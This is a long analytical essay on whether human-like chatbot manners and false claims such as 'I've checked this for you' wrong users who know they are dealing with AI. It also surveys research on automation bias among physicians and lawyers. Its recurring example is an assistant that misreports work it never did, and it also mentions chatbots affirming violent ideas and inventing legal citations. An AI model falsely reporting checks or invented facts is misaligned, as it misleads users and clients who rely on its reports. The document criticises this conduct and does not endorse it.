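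An impression can affect someone who knows it is false. Gendler, for example, sets her watch five minutes fast, and it makes her hurry although she knows it's wrong. There is also some evidence about repetition. *The illusory truth effect leads to the spread of misinformation* links repeated exposure to a greater willingness to share false claims. However, repetition had only a weak effect on how accurate statements seemed. In the paper's statistical model, whether a statement was true had about ten times as much effect as whether participants had seen it before.

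A weak influence can still settle a close decision. The carpenter has a ruler, but the accountant often has no comparable check unless she looks up the deadline. If she is undecided about looking it up, a slight sense that somebody careful has already done the work could be enough to stop her. It probably wouldn't be enough if she had a definite reason to think the date was wrong.

A more serious problem is that the early studies are old and small. The 1994 politeness experiment had ten people in each condition. Heyselaar repeated it with 132 participants, following the original scripts, and the average rating was 5.7 on both computers. The original difference was about one and a half standard deviations, and the new sample was large enough to detect a difference a third of that size. Heyselaar concludes that people respond socially to a technology only while it is new, which contradicts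 the claim that thinking and experience make no difference.

Heyselaar mentions another possible explanation, which is that participants may have been polite to both machines because people now expect computers to share data. The ratings are consistent with this, since the rating on the same computer hardly changed between the two studies, while the rating on the other computer rose from 4.5 to 5.7. But comparing Stanford students in the 1990s with Dutch students in 2022 is risky, and the data-sharing explanation would need its own test.

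Results with other machines are also mixed. A replication record lists one attempt to replicate *Are People Polite to Computers?* (Nass, Moon and Carney, 1999), which Leichtmann and Nitsch made with robots in 2020, and it failed. Aharoni and Fridlund (2007) found that people didn't give a computer interviewer the social standing they gave one they took to be human. More recently, *One size fits all?* reported that people were less considerate towards robots than towards other people. These last two results show that people don't treat machines just like humans, but an impression can still persist if it makes people act differently than they would towards a machine without the human-like cues.

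It is uncertain whether any of this carries over to language models. Heyselaar's desktop computer had almost no human-like cues, so the fact that people weren't polite to it is weak evidence about how they would treat a chatbot that remembers a user's name and sympathises with her. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* predicts that people will respond socially to chatbots because chatbots are still new and have richer cues. If newness is the reason, the responses should fade as people get used to chatbots. Gambino, Fox and Ratan (2020), in *Building a Stronger CASA*, suggest instead that people learn separate social habits for dealing with media rather than borrowing the ones they use with each other. Reinecke cites a survey that found more anthropomorphism among frequent users of language models, which is evidence against fading, although people who see a mind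 in a chatbot may use it more.

### Evidence that would decide between the two views

The two views make different predictions about people who already know the system's limits, so experiments with current chatbots could test which is right. Participants would first have to say, or preferably bet, that the chatbot doesn't understand them and that its wording doesn't show whether it has checked anything. Everyone would then get the same answers with the same errors, and only the manner of presentation would vary. Researchers would record what participants did, such as whether they opened a source or how much they staked on an answer. Asking them whether the tone had influenced them would be of little use, since Nass's participants denied being polite to the computer even though they had been.

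If the AI's manner still changed how these participants acted, their impression of it would have outlasted their knowledge of its limits. But if the difference disappeared when errors cost them money, or after a short reminder, inattention would seem the more likely cause, as in the photocopier study. The test would also need more than one session, because Heyselaar's account predicts that the effect weakens over months of use, while the research on repetition gives some reason to expect the opposite.

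Experimenters would also need to vary sympathy and claims of checking separately. Suppose "I've checked this for you" made people check less, but only if they hadn't already ruled out that the assistant had checked. The sentence would then have worked by giving them an ordinary false belief, not through a persistent impression.

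## The view that presentation can wrong people it does not fool

Some philosophers would say that companies can wrong informed users even if these experiments showed that such users behave the same way however human a chatbot sounds. They reject a premise of the argument that informed users are not deceived, which is that a human-like manner can wrong people only by fooling them. Some define deception so that a statement can be deceptive even if no one intends it to be, or even if it doesn't fool the reader. Others think the wrong lies in manipulation, loss of autonomy, disrespect or unfairness.

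These approaches lead to different conclusions about the accountant's case. In both versions, the assistant offers its kind word, gives a wrong date and falsely says "I've checked this for you". In one, the accountant looks up the deadline herself and loses only a few minutes. In the other, she files late and her client pays a penalty.

### Judging a statement by its effects

A chatbot can mislead someone without anyone intending it. If a language model invents a slander about a real person, its makers did not intend the falsehood, and philosophers disagree about whether the model can intend anything. In *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, Tarsney (2024) therefore defines deception by its effect on the reader. A statement is deceptive about a question if it tends to move her beliefs about that question further from those she would endorse under *semi-ideal conditions*. It is manipulative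 if it tends to do the same to her behaviour. Under these conditions, she has seen all the relevant information available to humanity and has had enough time to think. They are only semi-ideal because she may still reason badly.

Tarsney deliberately leaves the final judgement to the reader, because a standard based on which beliefs are rational would let developers mislead people for their own good. Developers could, for instance, hide evidence of a vaccine's side effects so that people stay sensibly confident in vaccines. Researchers could also test Tarsney's standard by recording what people believe before and after they read a chatbot's answer, and what they endorse once they have researched the question. Tarsney expects this to take thousands of hours of work for a single model, and so proposes training separate AI systems to flag misleading statements and add context.

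Suppose the accountant starts out thinking it 50% likely that the assistant has looked up the date. If she had read everything public about how often assistants invent such reports, her estimate would be 40%. The sentence "I've checked this for you" raises her estimate to 90%. It is deceptive because it widens the gap between her estimate and the better-informed one from 10 points to 50. It is also manipulative if it persuades her to skip a check that she would have endorsed on reflection.

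If she distrusts the reply, her estimate may not change. The sentence could still be deceptive, because the definition is about what a statement *tends* to do. Tarsney doesn't specify whether this means its tendency with this reader or with readers in general. If it means readers in general, a statement can be deceptive even when it happens to fool nobody.

The standard also applies to the impression that the assistant understands her, even though nobody can prove that impression false. By this standard, the kind word deceives her if it makes her surer that the assistant understands her than she would be after studying the debate. An informed user might not take the kind word as evidence, in which case it doesn't deceive her.

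Berger (2026), in *Defining Strategic AI Deception Through Generalized Propositional Attitudes*, objects that definitions of this type are too broad because they group simple behaviour with behaviour that could cause large-scale harm. Berger reserves "strategic deception" for a system that acts as it does because it has something like a belief that a claim is false and something like a desire that the user accept it. The accountant's assistant would qualify only if it somehow registered that no search had taken place and wrote the sentence to make her think otherwise. Producing a common phrase out of habit wouldn't be enough. That distinction is useful to people who study dangerous AI, but it matters less to the accountant, who needs an accurate report either way.

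A bigger problem for her case is that the standard doesn't distinguish a mistake from a misrepresentation. The tax authority publishes the real deadline, so the wrong date also moves her away from the belief she would hold with full information. By this standard, the date is therefore as deceptive as the sentence about checking.

The standard may also miss some misrepresentations. Only the company's logs record whether the assistant ran a search, and on a strict reading those logs are not available to humanity. If public evidence showed that the assistant's reports of running a search were nearly always true, even a well-informed user would believe a rare false one, so it would not count as deceptive under the standard.

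### Pretence and concealment

Other writers look at what a human-like cue is about. Danaher, in *Robot Betrayal*, divides deception by robots into three kinds:

- *External state deception* is about the world outside the robot, such as a tax deadline.
- *Superficial state deception* suggests that the robot has a capacity or inner state that it lacks.
- *Hidden state deception* conceals a capacity or inner state that the robot has.

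In each case, the signal must violate the expectations people normally attach to it and serve an ulterior purpose, whether the robot's or that of someone behind it.

Apparent sympathy from a machine looks like a clear case of superficial state deception. Sherry Turkle, who studies people's relationships with technology, thinks it tricks them into seeing a mutual relationship where there is none, since "simulated feeling is never feeling". Danaher argues that such signals usually don't deceive. People can't observe each other's feelings directly, so a woman has to judge from her partner's behaviour whether her partner loves her. Some people lack much of the usual brain tissue but behave normally, and nobody doubts their feelings. Danaher concludes that if a robot consistently behaves as if it cares, people are justified in treating the care as genuine. This position, which Danaher calls *ethical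 behaviourism*, is a claim about evidence and doesn't imply that caring is only behaviour.

The kind word about the busy season is then innocent, provided the rest of the assistant's behaviour fits it. "I've checked this for you" is harder to excuse if the assistant checked nothing. Danaher's defence of simulated feeling relies on there being no better evidence of feeling than behaviour, but a log would show whether the assistant had run a search. Danaher also accepts that a signal deceives if it conflicts with other evidence about the robot, as the false report would conflict with the log. It is less clear whether the report serves an ulterior end, though it might if the company had trained the assistant to produce whatever users rate highly.

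Danaher was writing about robots, and ethical behaviourism is harder to defend when applied to language models. A dog's whimper is good evidence of pain partly because the dog didn't learn to whimper from millions of examples. A model's sympathetic phrases are weaker evidence of feeling because it learned them from human writing. Danaher would reply that people should look at a wider range of behaviour, but most of a chatbot's behaviour is producing text, which it also learned from human writing.

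Danaher criticizes hidden state deception most strongly. The standard example, from the legal scholar Margot Kaminski and colleagues, is a robot that turns its eyes away from someone while a concealed camera keeps recording. Danaher considers this a betrayal if the person has a "thick" relation with the robot. The philosopher Avishai Margalit uses that term for relations with a shared history and sense of belonging, such as friendship, which carry duties of loyalty that a market exchange does not.

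An informed user is poorly protected against hidden state deception, because knowing that something is a machine doesn't tell her whose interests it serves. If the accountant's assistant sounded like a loyal colleague while passing her clients' details to advertisers, the company would be deceiving her even if every date the assistant gave her was right. Her relationship with the assistant is hardly thick, but Danaher points out that the law already imposes duties of loyalty on some professionals, such as lawyers, and could extend them to robots. But nothing in the case as described suggests a hidden purpose, so there is no betrayal.

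Brenda Leong and Evan Selinger discuss the robot with averted eyes in *Robot Eyes Wide Shut* (2019) as an example of *dishonest anthropomorphism*, the use of human-like cues to give a misleading impression of what a machine is doing. According to Danaher's summary, they argue that such cues automatically lead people to expect human abilities and limits. A machine can exploit those expectations because it may have abilities that people lack, such as infrared vision. Leong and Selinger want robots to signal clearly what they are doing.

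When a colleague says she has checked something, she has normally opened a document or a website. The assistant said it had checked without doing either, which was dishonest whether or not the accountant believed it. The kind word is not obviously dishonest in this sense, because it doesn't conceal anything the assistant is doing.

Danaher objects that Leong and Selinger fail to distinguish pretending to have a capacity from hiding one. The philosophers Luisa Damiano and Paul Dumouchel have a more basic objection. They agree that people respond automatically to human-like cues, but conclude that this response requires no false belief, so there is usually no deception. Leong and Selinger instead conclude from the same psychology that people need protection, because they can't easily stop themselves from responding. Both could be right if the response is what Gendler calls an alief, in which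 case it would be better to accuse the company of manipulation than of deception.

### Hidden influence

In *Online Manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2018) define manipulation as hidden influence that subverts another person's power to make decisions. In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, they add that online manipulation works by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how people decide. They recognise that it can cost people money but think the deeper harm is to people's autonomy, so someone who loses no money can still have a complaint.

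Knowing that she is dealing with an AI would not help the accountant see this influence. The company might, for example, have tried several tones and kept the one that most often stopped tired professionals from looking elsewhere, and she could not tell this from the reply. If the company did this and she relied on the date as a result, it manipulated her. If she checked the date, it tried to manipulate her and failed. But if the assistant picked up its friendly manner from its training text, nobody targeted a weakness of hers, so nobody manipulated her or tried to, whether or not she checked the date. The verdict depends on how the company designed the product, which outsiders rarely know.

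Companies may also influence users without any single identifiable trick. Narwane, Gunawan and Kollnig (2026), in *Exploring the "Banality" of Deception in Generative AI*, argue that deception is moving from visible website features into default settings, automatic suggestions and ordinary conversation. They take up Simone Natale's idea that users play a part in their own deception, and suggest adding small obstacles that make users stop and think (*friction*).

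Tarsney denies that manipulation has to be hidden, since advertisements and political messages can manipulate people who know exactly what is going on. If Susser and colleagues are right that it does, a company could end the manipulation by explaining its technique to users. On Tarsney's view, the explanation might change nothing, because what counts is whether users still make choices they wouldn't endorse on reflection.

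Views also differ on whether to judge the process or the result. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024) treats deception as always carrying a high degree of "process harm", because it bypasses a person's ability to decide rationally. On this view, deception could harm the accountant even if the date happened to be right. Tarsney is wary of criticising influence just because it bypasses deliberation. People also bypass deliberation when they simply believe a trustworthy adviser, and they are often better off for it. The process view needs to distinguish this trust from the trust that "I've checked this for you" encourages. The difference may be that the adviser has earned the trust, while the sentence only imitates the grounds for it.

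*Autonomy and online manipulation* raises a more basic objection to Susser and colleagues, that a person can be fully autonomous while somebody manipulates her. A man who waits until his friend is in a good mood before asking for a loan may be manipulating her, but she can still decide for her own reasons. If so, critics can't infer from a chatbot's manipulative design that its users have lost autonomy, and have to study the users to show it.

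### Grading what a system claims to be

Designers need guidance before anyone has studied the users. Babel, Saunderson and Rismani (2026), in *Towards A Framework for Levels of Anthropomorphic Deception in Robots and AI*, therefore grade systems by what they claim about themselves:

| Level | What the system claims | Example | When it might be acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing human-like | A delivery robot that doesn't speak | Machines that work without conversation |
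| 1 | Human-like features, with reminders that it is a machine | "Remember, I am just a robot" | Most applications |
| 2 | Aims and agency of its own, without correction | "I believe in you! Keep going!" | Only for a strong reason, such as better learning |
| 3 | Feelings, desires or a lasting self | "I will miss you if you die" | Rare cases, such as preventing a suicide until human help arrives |

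They want users to consent at every level, and they don't think a clause in a user agreement would be enough. They imagine a conversation in which the system explains its aims, the methods it may use and the risks, with examples.

"I've checked this for you" puts the accountant's assistant at Level 2, because it presents the assistant as acting like an agent and doesn't correct that impression. An expression of sympathy moves it towards Level 3. Babel and colleagues give information-retrieval assistants as an example of systems that belong at Level 1, so this one is presented as more of an agent than it should be. The level depends on the assistant's design, so it doesn't matter whether the accountant relied on the date.

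A correction can be true without addressing the falsehood that matters. Babel and colleagues imagine a robot vacuum cleaner that says "I love to vacuum!", which takes it from Level 0 to Level 3. It can return to Level 1 by adding that it was joking and is a robot that can't really love. By the same reasoning, "I'm only an AI, but I've checked this for you" would seemingly satisfy Level 1, even though the claim to have checked, which is what matters to the accountant, is still false. The framework measures how much like a person the system claims to be, not how accurately it reports its work.

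The framework can also penalise useful language. Babel and colleagues treat "I think" as hiding that a chatbot is doing statistical calculations, but "I think it's the 31st" might warn a user that the date is uncertain. They also say they take no position on whether AI could be sentient, yet call artificial selfhood "an explicit lie". They present the framework as a preliminary draft that needs testing with users.

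### Autonomy without an intention to deceive

In *Undisclosed Conversational AIs*, Marchegiani (2024) offers two tests of whether a false belief reduces a person's autonomy, understood as the ability to act according to one's values. Under the *intention test*, a false belief reduces her autonomy if she needs an accurate belief for her choice to match her intention. For example, a traveller who wants to go to Oxford but boards a train to Cambridge by mistake is not doing what she intends. Under the *materiality test*, a false belief reduces her autonomy if it concerns something that a reasonable person in her position would take into account. Marchegiani adapts this test from the rules on medical consent in *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board*, a 2015 UK Supreme Court case. Neither test requires that anyone intended to cause the false belief.

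Marchegiani uses the tests to argue that companies reduce people's autonomy by letting them mistake a chatbot for a human. In a 2019 sales experiment the paper cites, chatbots sold as much as experienced staff when customers didn't know they were talking to a chatbot, but sales fell by about 80% when customers knew. This suggests that the identity of the speaker matters to people's decisions. It also suggests that people can act very differently once they know they are dealing with a machine, which makes the argument harder to extend to informed users.

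The tests, however, apply to any false belief, including the belief that an assistant has looked something up. If the accountant relies on the date, she fails both tests. She intended to file by a date that somebody had looked up, and any reasonable accountant would want to know whether anybody had. Her autonomy is reduced even if the date is right. If she checks the deadline, she bases her decision to file on what she found out herself, and her autonomy is intact.

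Babel and colleagues report that Marchegiani took the argument further in a 2025 article, arguing that false beliefs about chatbots lead people to apply social norms where they don't belong, and that this can continue even when they know they are using a chatbot. The 2024 essay has an example of what this might involve. A customer called Smith is patient and polite in a help chat because she doesn't want to hurt the feelings of the person she imagines at the other end. No such person exists, so her politeness fails to do what she intends.

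A loss of autonomy is harder to find in an informed user. If she thanks a chatbot out of habit, she may have no false belief for the tests to apply to. If she is polite because she likes being polite, her action matches her intention. The argument is stronger when users share confidences. As Marchegiani notes, people tell each other things partly because they expect listeners to forget details and to use good judgement about what to repeat. A user who knows that she is typing to a machine may still share a client's affairs with the same expectations, without considering how long the company keeps the conversation, which a reasonable person would take into account.

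A critic could accept all these examples but deny that autonomy is the problem. The traveller on the Cambridge train is badly informed, but she still acts on her own reasons, and nobody has taken control of her life. Marchegiani acknowledges that some philosophers reject the link between false belief and autonomy, but assumes there is one for the sake of argument.

### Simulated care and respect

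Most of the criticism so far concerns the sentence about checking. Some people also object to the kind word, because they think imitation sympathy is disrespectful even to a person who recognises it.

Bhat and Long show how common such sympathy is. In early 2025, Bhat held ten scripted conversations with each of six chatbots, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and found that they used warm, affirming language. When a user mentioned feeling lonely, Claude generated phrases such as "I'm here for you" and "you matter". Bhat and Long distinguish *emotional plausibility*, the illusion that a system understands feelings, from *emotional truth*, the user's recognition that it has none. They think designers should make sure the illusion doesn't displace the recognition. They also found that Character.AI and Replika sometimes gave warm and supportive replies to violent ideas.

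That last finding suggests a reason to object to a chatbot's kind words. People value a friend's sympathy partly because the friend has paid attention to them and might have responded differently. A chatbot that responds warmly to whatever its user writes gives her words of recognition, although nobody has recognised her. One might say that the company has chosen to manage her feelings instead of telling her plainly what the product can do.

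An argument about dignity goes further and holds that self-respect requires people not to treat things that lack moral standing as their equals. On this view, a company that draws users into apologising to a chatbot or thanking it leads them to lower themselves, even if they know what they are talking to. Monti et al. (2026) explore a related possibility, that the push to make machines seem human reflects badly on the people who use them, since psychologists have described seeing a mind in a thing and denying one to a person as opposite processes. This is a working hypothesis, and showing that two processes are opposites doesn't show that one causes the other.

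Ordinary politeness is a problem for all these arguments. A cashier who wishes every customer a nice day is following a company script, and few customers feel insulted. People also talk to their plants and thank their cars without seeming to demean themselves. If "I hope the busy season isn't too hard on you" is a similar formula, and both the company and the accountant know it, she has little to complain about. The complaint is stronger when somebody is in distress and a company uses apparent sympathy to keep her talking.

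Coeckelbergh's point that users help create the illusion applies here too. Kaczmarek's *Is there anything wrong with allowing oneself to feel liked* considers the ethics of self-deception in emotional relationships with AI. But a company may have built its companion chatbot to make such self-deception easy.

Any disrespect in the kind word is the same whether or not the accountant's client pays a penalty, and it would remain even if the assistant had checked the deadline and got it right.

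### Weighing harms and benefits

A company that accepts some of these criticisms might still think that a friendly manner does more good than harm. Sharkey and Sharkey (2021), in *We need to talk about deception in social robotics!*, leave room for this defence. They focus on the person who ends up with a false belief, and so hold that robots can deceive without anybody intending it. But they consider such deception wrong when it harms individuals or society, rather than only when it benefits the deceiver. Alistair Isaac and Will Bridewell, whose work Danaher discusses, go further, and think robots should sometimes deceive people for a greater good, such as getting along with them.

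If the accountant checks the date, she has little to complain about under this approach, because she loses only a few minutes. If she relies on it, the penalty is a clear harm, and the pleasant tone hardly makes up for it. But a company chooses how its assistant sounds across millions of conversations, and most of the answers may be right. A false report of checking could then pass the test most of the time, only because the date happened to be right. People who think she was entitled to a true report will take this as an objection to judging by results. Sharkey and Sharkey could answer that the social effects also count, since false reports teach people to disregard true ones.

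Medical ethics offers a way to consider more than outcomes. In *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*, Tom Beauchamp and James Childress set out four principles: respect for autonomy, beneficence (doing good), nonmaleficence (avoiding harm) and justice. These principles suit chatbots that offer mental-health support, where a caring manner may be part of the treatment.

Respect for autonomy requires at least that patients know what they are talking to. *Exploring the Ethical Challenges of Conversational AI in Mental Health Care* describes articles that defend a right to this information. It also describes the case of Koko, a counselling app that was supposed to connect people with their peers but used ChatGPT instead. Telling patients may not be enough, however. *Your robot therapist is not your therapist* points out that mental illness can reduce people's autonomy before they open an app, and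 that good therapy helps them regain it through a supportive relationship. A chatbot that is available day and night and promises to make patients self-sufficient could leave them to deal with their problems alone.

Ferrario and colleagues note that some authors credit human-like chatbots with supporting well-being, inclusion and recovery from trauma, and these benefits would count under beneficence. *Anthropomorphic technology in everyday life* describes risks that weigh against them, including that a chatbot may delay a referral to a human for a patient whose depression is getting worse, and that patients may not realise it can't look after them in a crisis.

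If the accountant checks the date, the four principles support a mild criticism. The assistant gave her false information relevant to her decision, which is a small failure of respect for autonomy, but it did her almost no harm. If she relies on the date, the assistant also fails on nonmaleficence. The principles are less helpful when they conflict. Suppose a lonely patient feels better only because he half believes a chatbot cares about him. Beneficence favours leaving his belief alone, while respect for autonomy favours reminding him of its limits. Beauchamp and Childress give neither principle automatic priority, so two people could accept all four and still disagree about what the company should do. The principles were also written for clinicians, who know their patients, whereas a software company sells the same product to strangers.

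### Fairness to other people

The principle of justice is relevant because an informed user has more protection than most people but usually gets the same product. *Exploring the Ethical Challenges of Conversational AI in Mental Health Care* reports concern that it is especially unethical to let people with dementia or psychotic disorders mistake a chatbot for a human. Bhat and Long cite research showing that children attribute feelings to AI even when they can say that it is "just a machine". A manner that an informed user finds pleasant could badly mislead people in these groups.

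One test based on this view is whether a product's manner would be acceptable to the least protected people it is likely to reach. By that test, a company can't defend a default setting by pointing to users who see through it. In the accountant's case, the least protected person may be her client. He pays the penalty, but he never used the assistant, saw its error warning or agreed to any risk. If she checks the deadline, he is safe, but other people who use the same assistant may not be.

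The obvious objection is that this would require every product to suit its most vulnerable users, and so deprive everyone else of something they like. Companies could offer different versions to different groups, but they would have to identify the vulnerable users, which could be intrusive. A friendly assistant that a company sells only to accountancy firms is easier to defend. Fairness is also not a reason to think that the informed user has been wronged, because the complaint belongs to other people.

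### Where the verdicts differ

The table gives each framework's verdict on the two versions of the case.

| Framework | She checks and loses nothing | She relies on the date and her client pays | Deciding feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-ideal conditions | Deceptive if the sentence tends to mislead users in general | Deceptive, and manipulative if it stops her checking | Distance from the belief or choice she would endorse |
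| Three kinds of robotic deception | A deceptive report if it serves an ulterior end, but no betrayal | The same | Conflict with other evidence, or a hidden purpose |
| Dishonest anthropomorphism | Dishonest | Dishonest | Mismatch between the cue and what the system did |
| Hidden influence | At most a failed attempt | Manipulation if the company covertly exploited a weakness | How the company designed the manner |
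| Levels of anthropomorphic deception | Claims too much for its purpose | The same | Claims of agency or feeling without correction |
| Autonomy tests | Autonomy intact | Autonomy reduced | A false belief that matters to her choice |
| Respect | Possibly disrespectful | The same | Imitation sympathy |
| Harm against benefit | Little or nothing wrong | Wrong, unless wider benefits outweigh the harm | Results |
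| Four principles | A minor failure of respect for autonomy | Also a failure of nonmaleficence, and perhaps of justice | The balance of four duties |
| Fairness | Unfair if it puts other users at risk | Also unfair to the client | The least protected people affected |

The frameworks differ most on the accountant who checks. Those based on what happened to her, such as the autonomy tests, identify almost nothing wrong, while those based on the sentence or the design identify the same fault in both versions. The underlying question is whether she can complain about presentation that didn't fool her.

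In some everyday cases, a misleading presentation can wrong people it doesn't fool. A customer who notices that a shop's scales are wrong, and insists on paying the right price, still has a legitimate complaint about the scales. The shop owes accurate scales to all its customers, including those who bring their own, because customers use the shop's scales to decide what to pay. The accountant can make the same complaint about "I've checked this for you", since users rely on such reports to decide whether to look further. She can't make it about the kind word, because users don't need an assistant's sympathy to find out when a tax return is due.

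Suppose the assistant had kept the kind word and the wrong date but had written "I haven't looked this up". The charge of dishonest anthropomorphism would no longer apply, and the assistant would no longer fail the autonomy tests, because she would know what she needed to know about the date. If she filed without checking, much of the responsibility would be hers. The objection to imitation sympathy would still apply, and the assistant would still claim more feeling than Babel and colleagues think an information service should. Under Tarsney's standard, the wrong date would still be deceptive, though the admission might lead her to give the date little weight.

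## Whether knowing that AI errs protects people from its errors

When an assistant doesn't say whether it has looked something up, the accountant has only her general knowledge that AI makes mistakes to guide her. Researchers have tested how much such knowledge helps by giving wrong AI answers to people who had training in AI or long experience in their own field. They look for *overreliance*, which means acting on a wrong AI answer that one should have checked or rejected. The aim is *appropriate reliance*, which means accepting right answers and rejecting wrong ones, because a user who rejected everything would avoid overreliance but get no benefit from the system.

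### Trained physicians and planted errors

The most direct test is Qazi and colleagues' *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictitious patients from written descriptions. They could consult or ignore ChatGPT-4o's recommendations and could also use conventional reference sources.

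Half of the physicians received the recommendations unaltered. The other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. The trial's registry entry, Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, describes the errors as subtle but says trained doctors should be able to identify them.

Three doctors graded the diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps without knowing which group each physician was in. Physicians averaged 84.9% with error-free advice and 73.3% with flawed advice. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The adjusted gap was 18.3 points for the physicians' top-choice diagnosis.

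These averages understate the effect of wrong answers, because three of the six cases in the flawed group contained no planted error. If the two groups did equally well on those three, the gap on the other three must have been about twice as large, or 28 points. Under the same assumption, the unadjusted averages imply that the flawed group scored roughly 62% on the cases with planted errors. So the physicians often reasoned well despite the bad advice. Some of them may never have seen it, since NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT.

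Twenty hours of training didn't fully protect the physicians, and the trial can't show whether it helped at all, because there was no untrained group for comparison. The physicians had learned that ChatGPT is sometimes wrong, but they had little reason to expect planted errors in half of their cases. A level of trust that serves a doctor well in ordinary use could lead to many mistakes at that error rate.

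### Misleading advice and lost help

Both groups in the trial had AI assistance, but the control group's advice was correct. Wrong recommendations may have drawn the other physicians away from diagnoses they would have reached alone, and those physicians also missed the correct recommendations that helped the control group. Some accounts of the trial misdescribe this comparison. Patel, in the healthcare newsletter AI-Rx, attributes the 14-point gap to "AI exposure" and says that the "AI-assisted group" did worse.

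Let *R* be the average score with right advice, *N* the score with no advice and *W* the score with wrong advice. Then

*R* − *W* = (*R* − *N*) + (*N* − *W*).

The term *R* − *N* is the help the physicians lost, and *N* − *W* is the damage from being misled. The trial measured their sum but not *N*, so it can't separate them.

An earlier trial by the same team suggests that the lost help could be large. In *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, 58 physicians completed up to six cases. Those with access to a language model averaged 71.4%, and those with only conventional resources averaged 42.6%, an adjusted difference of 27.5 points. That is almost the same as the 28 points estimated above for the cases with planted errors. If AI help raised scores as much in the later trial, losing it could account for the entire gap, and the physicians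 who saw planted errors would have scored about the same with no AI.

This comparison is only suggestive. Even the physicians with AI in the earlier trial scored much lower than the error-free group in the later one, so the cases or the advice were probably not equivalent. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a paper on medical education, describes a simulated diagnostic study that did measure how its 223 healthcare professionals performed without advice. Correct AI advice greatly increased their chance of a right decision, but incorrect advice reduced their accuracy significantly below its level without advice.

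The earlier trial also supports training, but only indirectly. It showed that access to AI helped physicians who had all received AI training. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, had found that access to a language model didn't significantly improve the diagnostic reasoning of physicians in the United States. Training might explain the difference, but so might the physicians, the cases or the model. Neither trial compared trained physicians with untrained ones, so neither shows that training improved diagnoses.

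The language model working alone scored 11.5 points higher than the trained physicians who could consult it, so those physicians would have done better, on average, if they had deferred to it more. In the later trial, similarly trained physicians would have done better if they had deferred less on the cases with planted errors. Both groups knew that AI can be wrong, but they couldn't tell from that alone which recommendations to accept.

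### Experience in the field

Knowing a subject well might protect people better than knowing about AI, because an expert can recognise a wrong answer. Research on *automation bias*, the tendency to accept automated recommendations and disregard information that contradicts them, partly supports this idea.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms. The radiologists believed that a new AI product was suggesting a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for reporting mammograms. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

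| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped considerably, but the very experienced radiologists still got more than half of these mammograms wrong. Like the trial by Qazi and colleagues, the study compared right advice with wrong advice, so some of the drop in accuracy reflects the loss of correct advice. That loss is unlikely to explain the whole drop, because that would mean very experienced radiologists misclassify most such mammograms when working alone.

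*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a smaller study, found stronger protection. The odds of automation bias among residents with more radiology training were 0.09 times the odds among those with less. But the study included only 20 residents, who judged written descriptions of breast scans rather than the scans themselves.

Expertise may protect people less from an AI's errors when they see its answer before forming their own. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department, describes research in which clinicians resisted an AI's explanations better than laypeople did. Physicians tended to use an explanation to check their own thinking, while laypeople were more likely to adopt it. But clinicians deferred noticeably more to the AI when they saw its recommendation before making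 their own judgement.

The accountant also has experience, which would probably help her most when a date is implausible. She might notice if the assistant gave a deadline that fell on a public holiday. But a date that is a month off because the client's circumstances are slightly unusual looks much like a correct one.

### Knowing which answer to doubt

Qazi's team later tested a more specific kind of help in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026). They gave 72 AI-trained physicians six cases with optional ChatGPT-5.1 recommendations, and again planted clinically significant errors in three of the recommendations. Half of the physicians saw only the recommendations. The other half also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a traffic-light colour, averaged from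 three language models of different families. Physicians who saw this additional information scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

This result counts against the idea that people who know AI errs will inevitably over-rely on it. Trained physicians improved when they learned something about the particular recommendation, and the accountant has no such information when right and wrong dates read alike. But the trial combined the benchmark figure with the case-by-case ratings, so it can't show how much each contributed. The score also covers all six cases together, so it doesn't show whether the physicians improved mainly by rejecting wrong recommendations or by accepting right ones.

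The study's design may also have favoured the traffic lights. The researchers inserted the errors into ChatGPT's advice, so the other models were not especially likely to make the same mistakes. In ordinary use, several models might share an error that is common in their training text, which would make their ratings falsely reassuring.

People can also learn in advance what kinds of questions a system gets wrong. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, review research in which telling people where an AI tended to fail helped them catch its errors and rely on it more appropriately in three domains. They consider such targeted knowledge more promising than general warnings, but stress that the evidence is limited.

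Blanchard and colleagues also separate three things that studies often run together:

- *scepticism*, recognising that an answer may be wrong or need checking;
- *verification*, checking it against another source;
- *reliance*, letting it affect a decision.

A person can be sceptical of an answer without checking it, or check it and still miss the error, perhaps because her second source is wrong too. She can also reject an answer without checking it. Most of the studies in their review measured reliance but not scepticism or checking. If the accountant files on the wrong date, that alone doesn't show whether she failed to doubt the date or doubted it but was too busy to look it up. Training that increases doubt would help in the first case but perhaps not in the second.

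### Lawyers who knew the risk

Lawyers' use of AI provides evidence from outside the laboratory. A language model can invent a court decision, with a name, a date and quotations, but a lawyer can usually find out in minutes whether it exists. In 2023, lawyers in the New York case *Mata v. Avianca* cited at least six decisions that ChatGPT had invented. According to Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database, they at first stood by the decisions and submitted purported copies, which ChatGPT had also generated.

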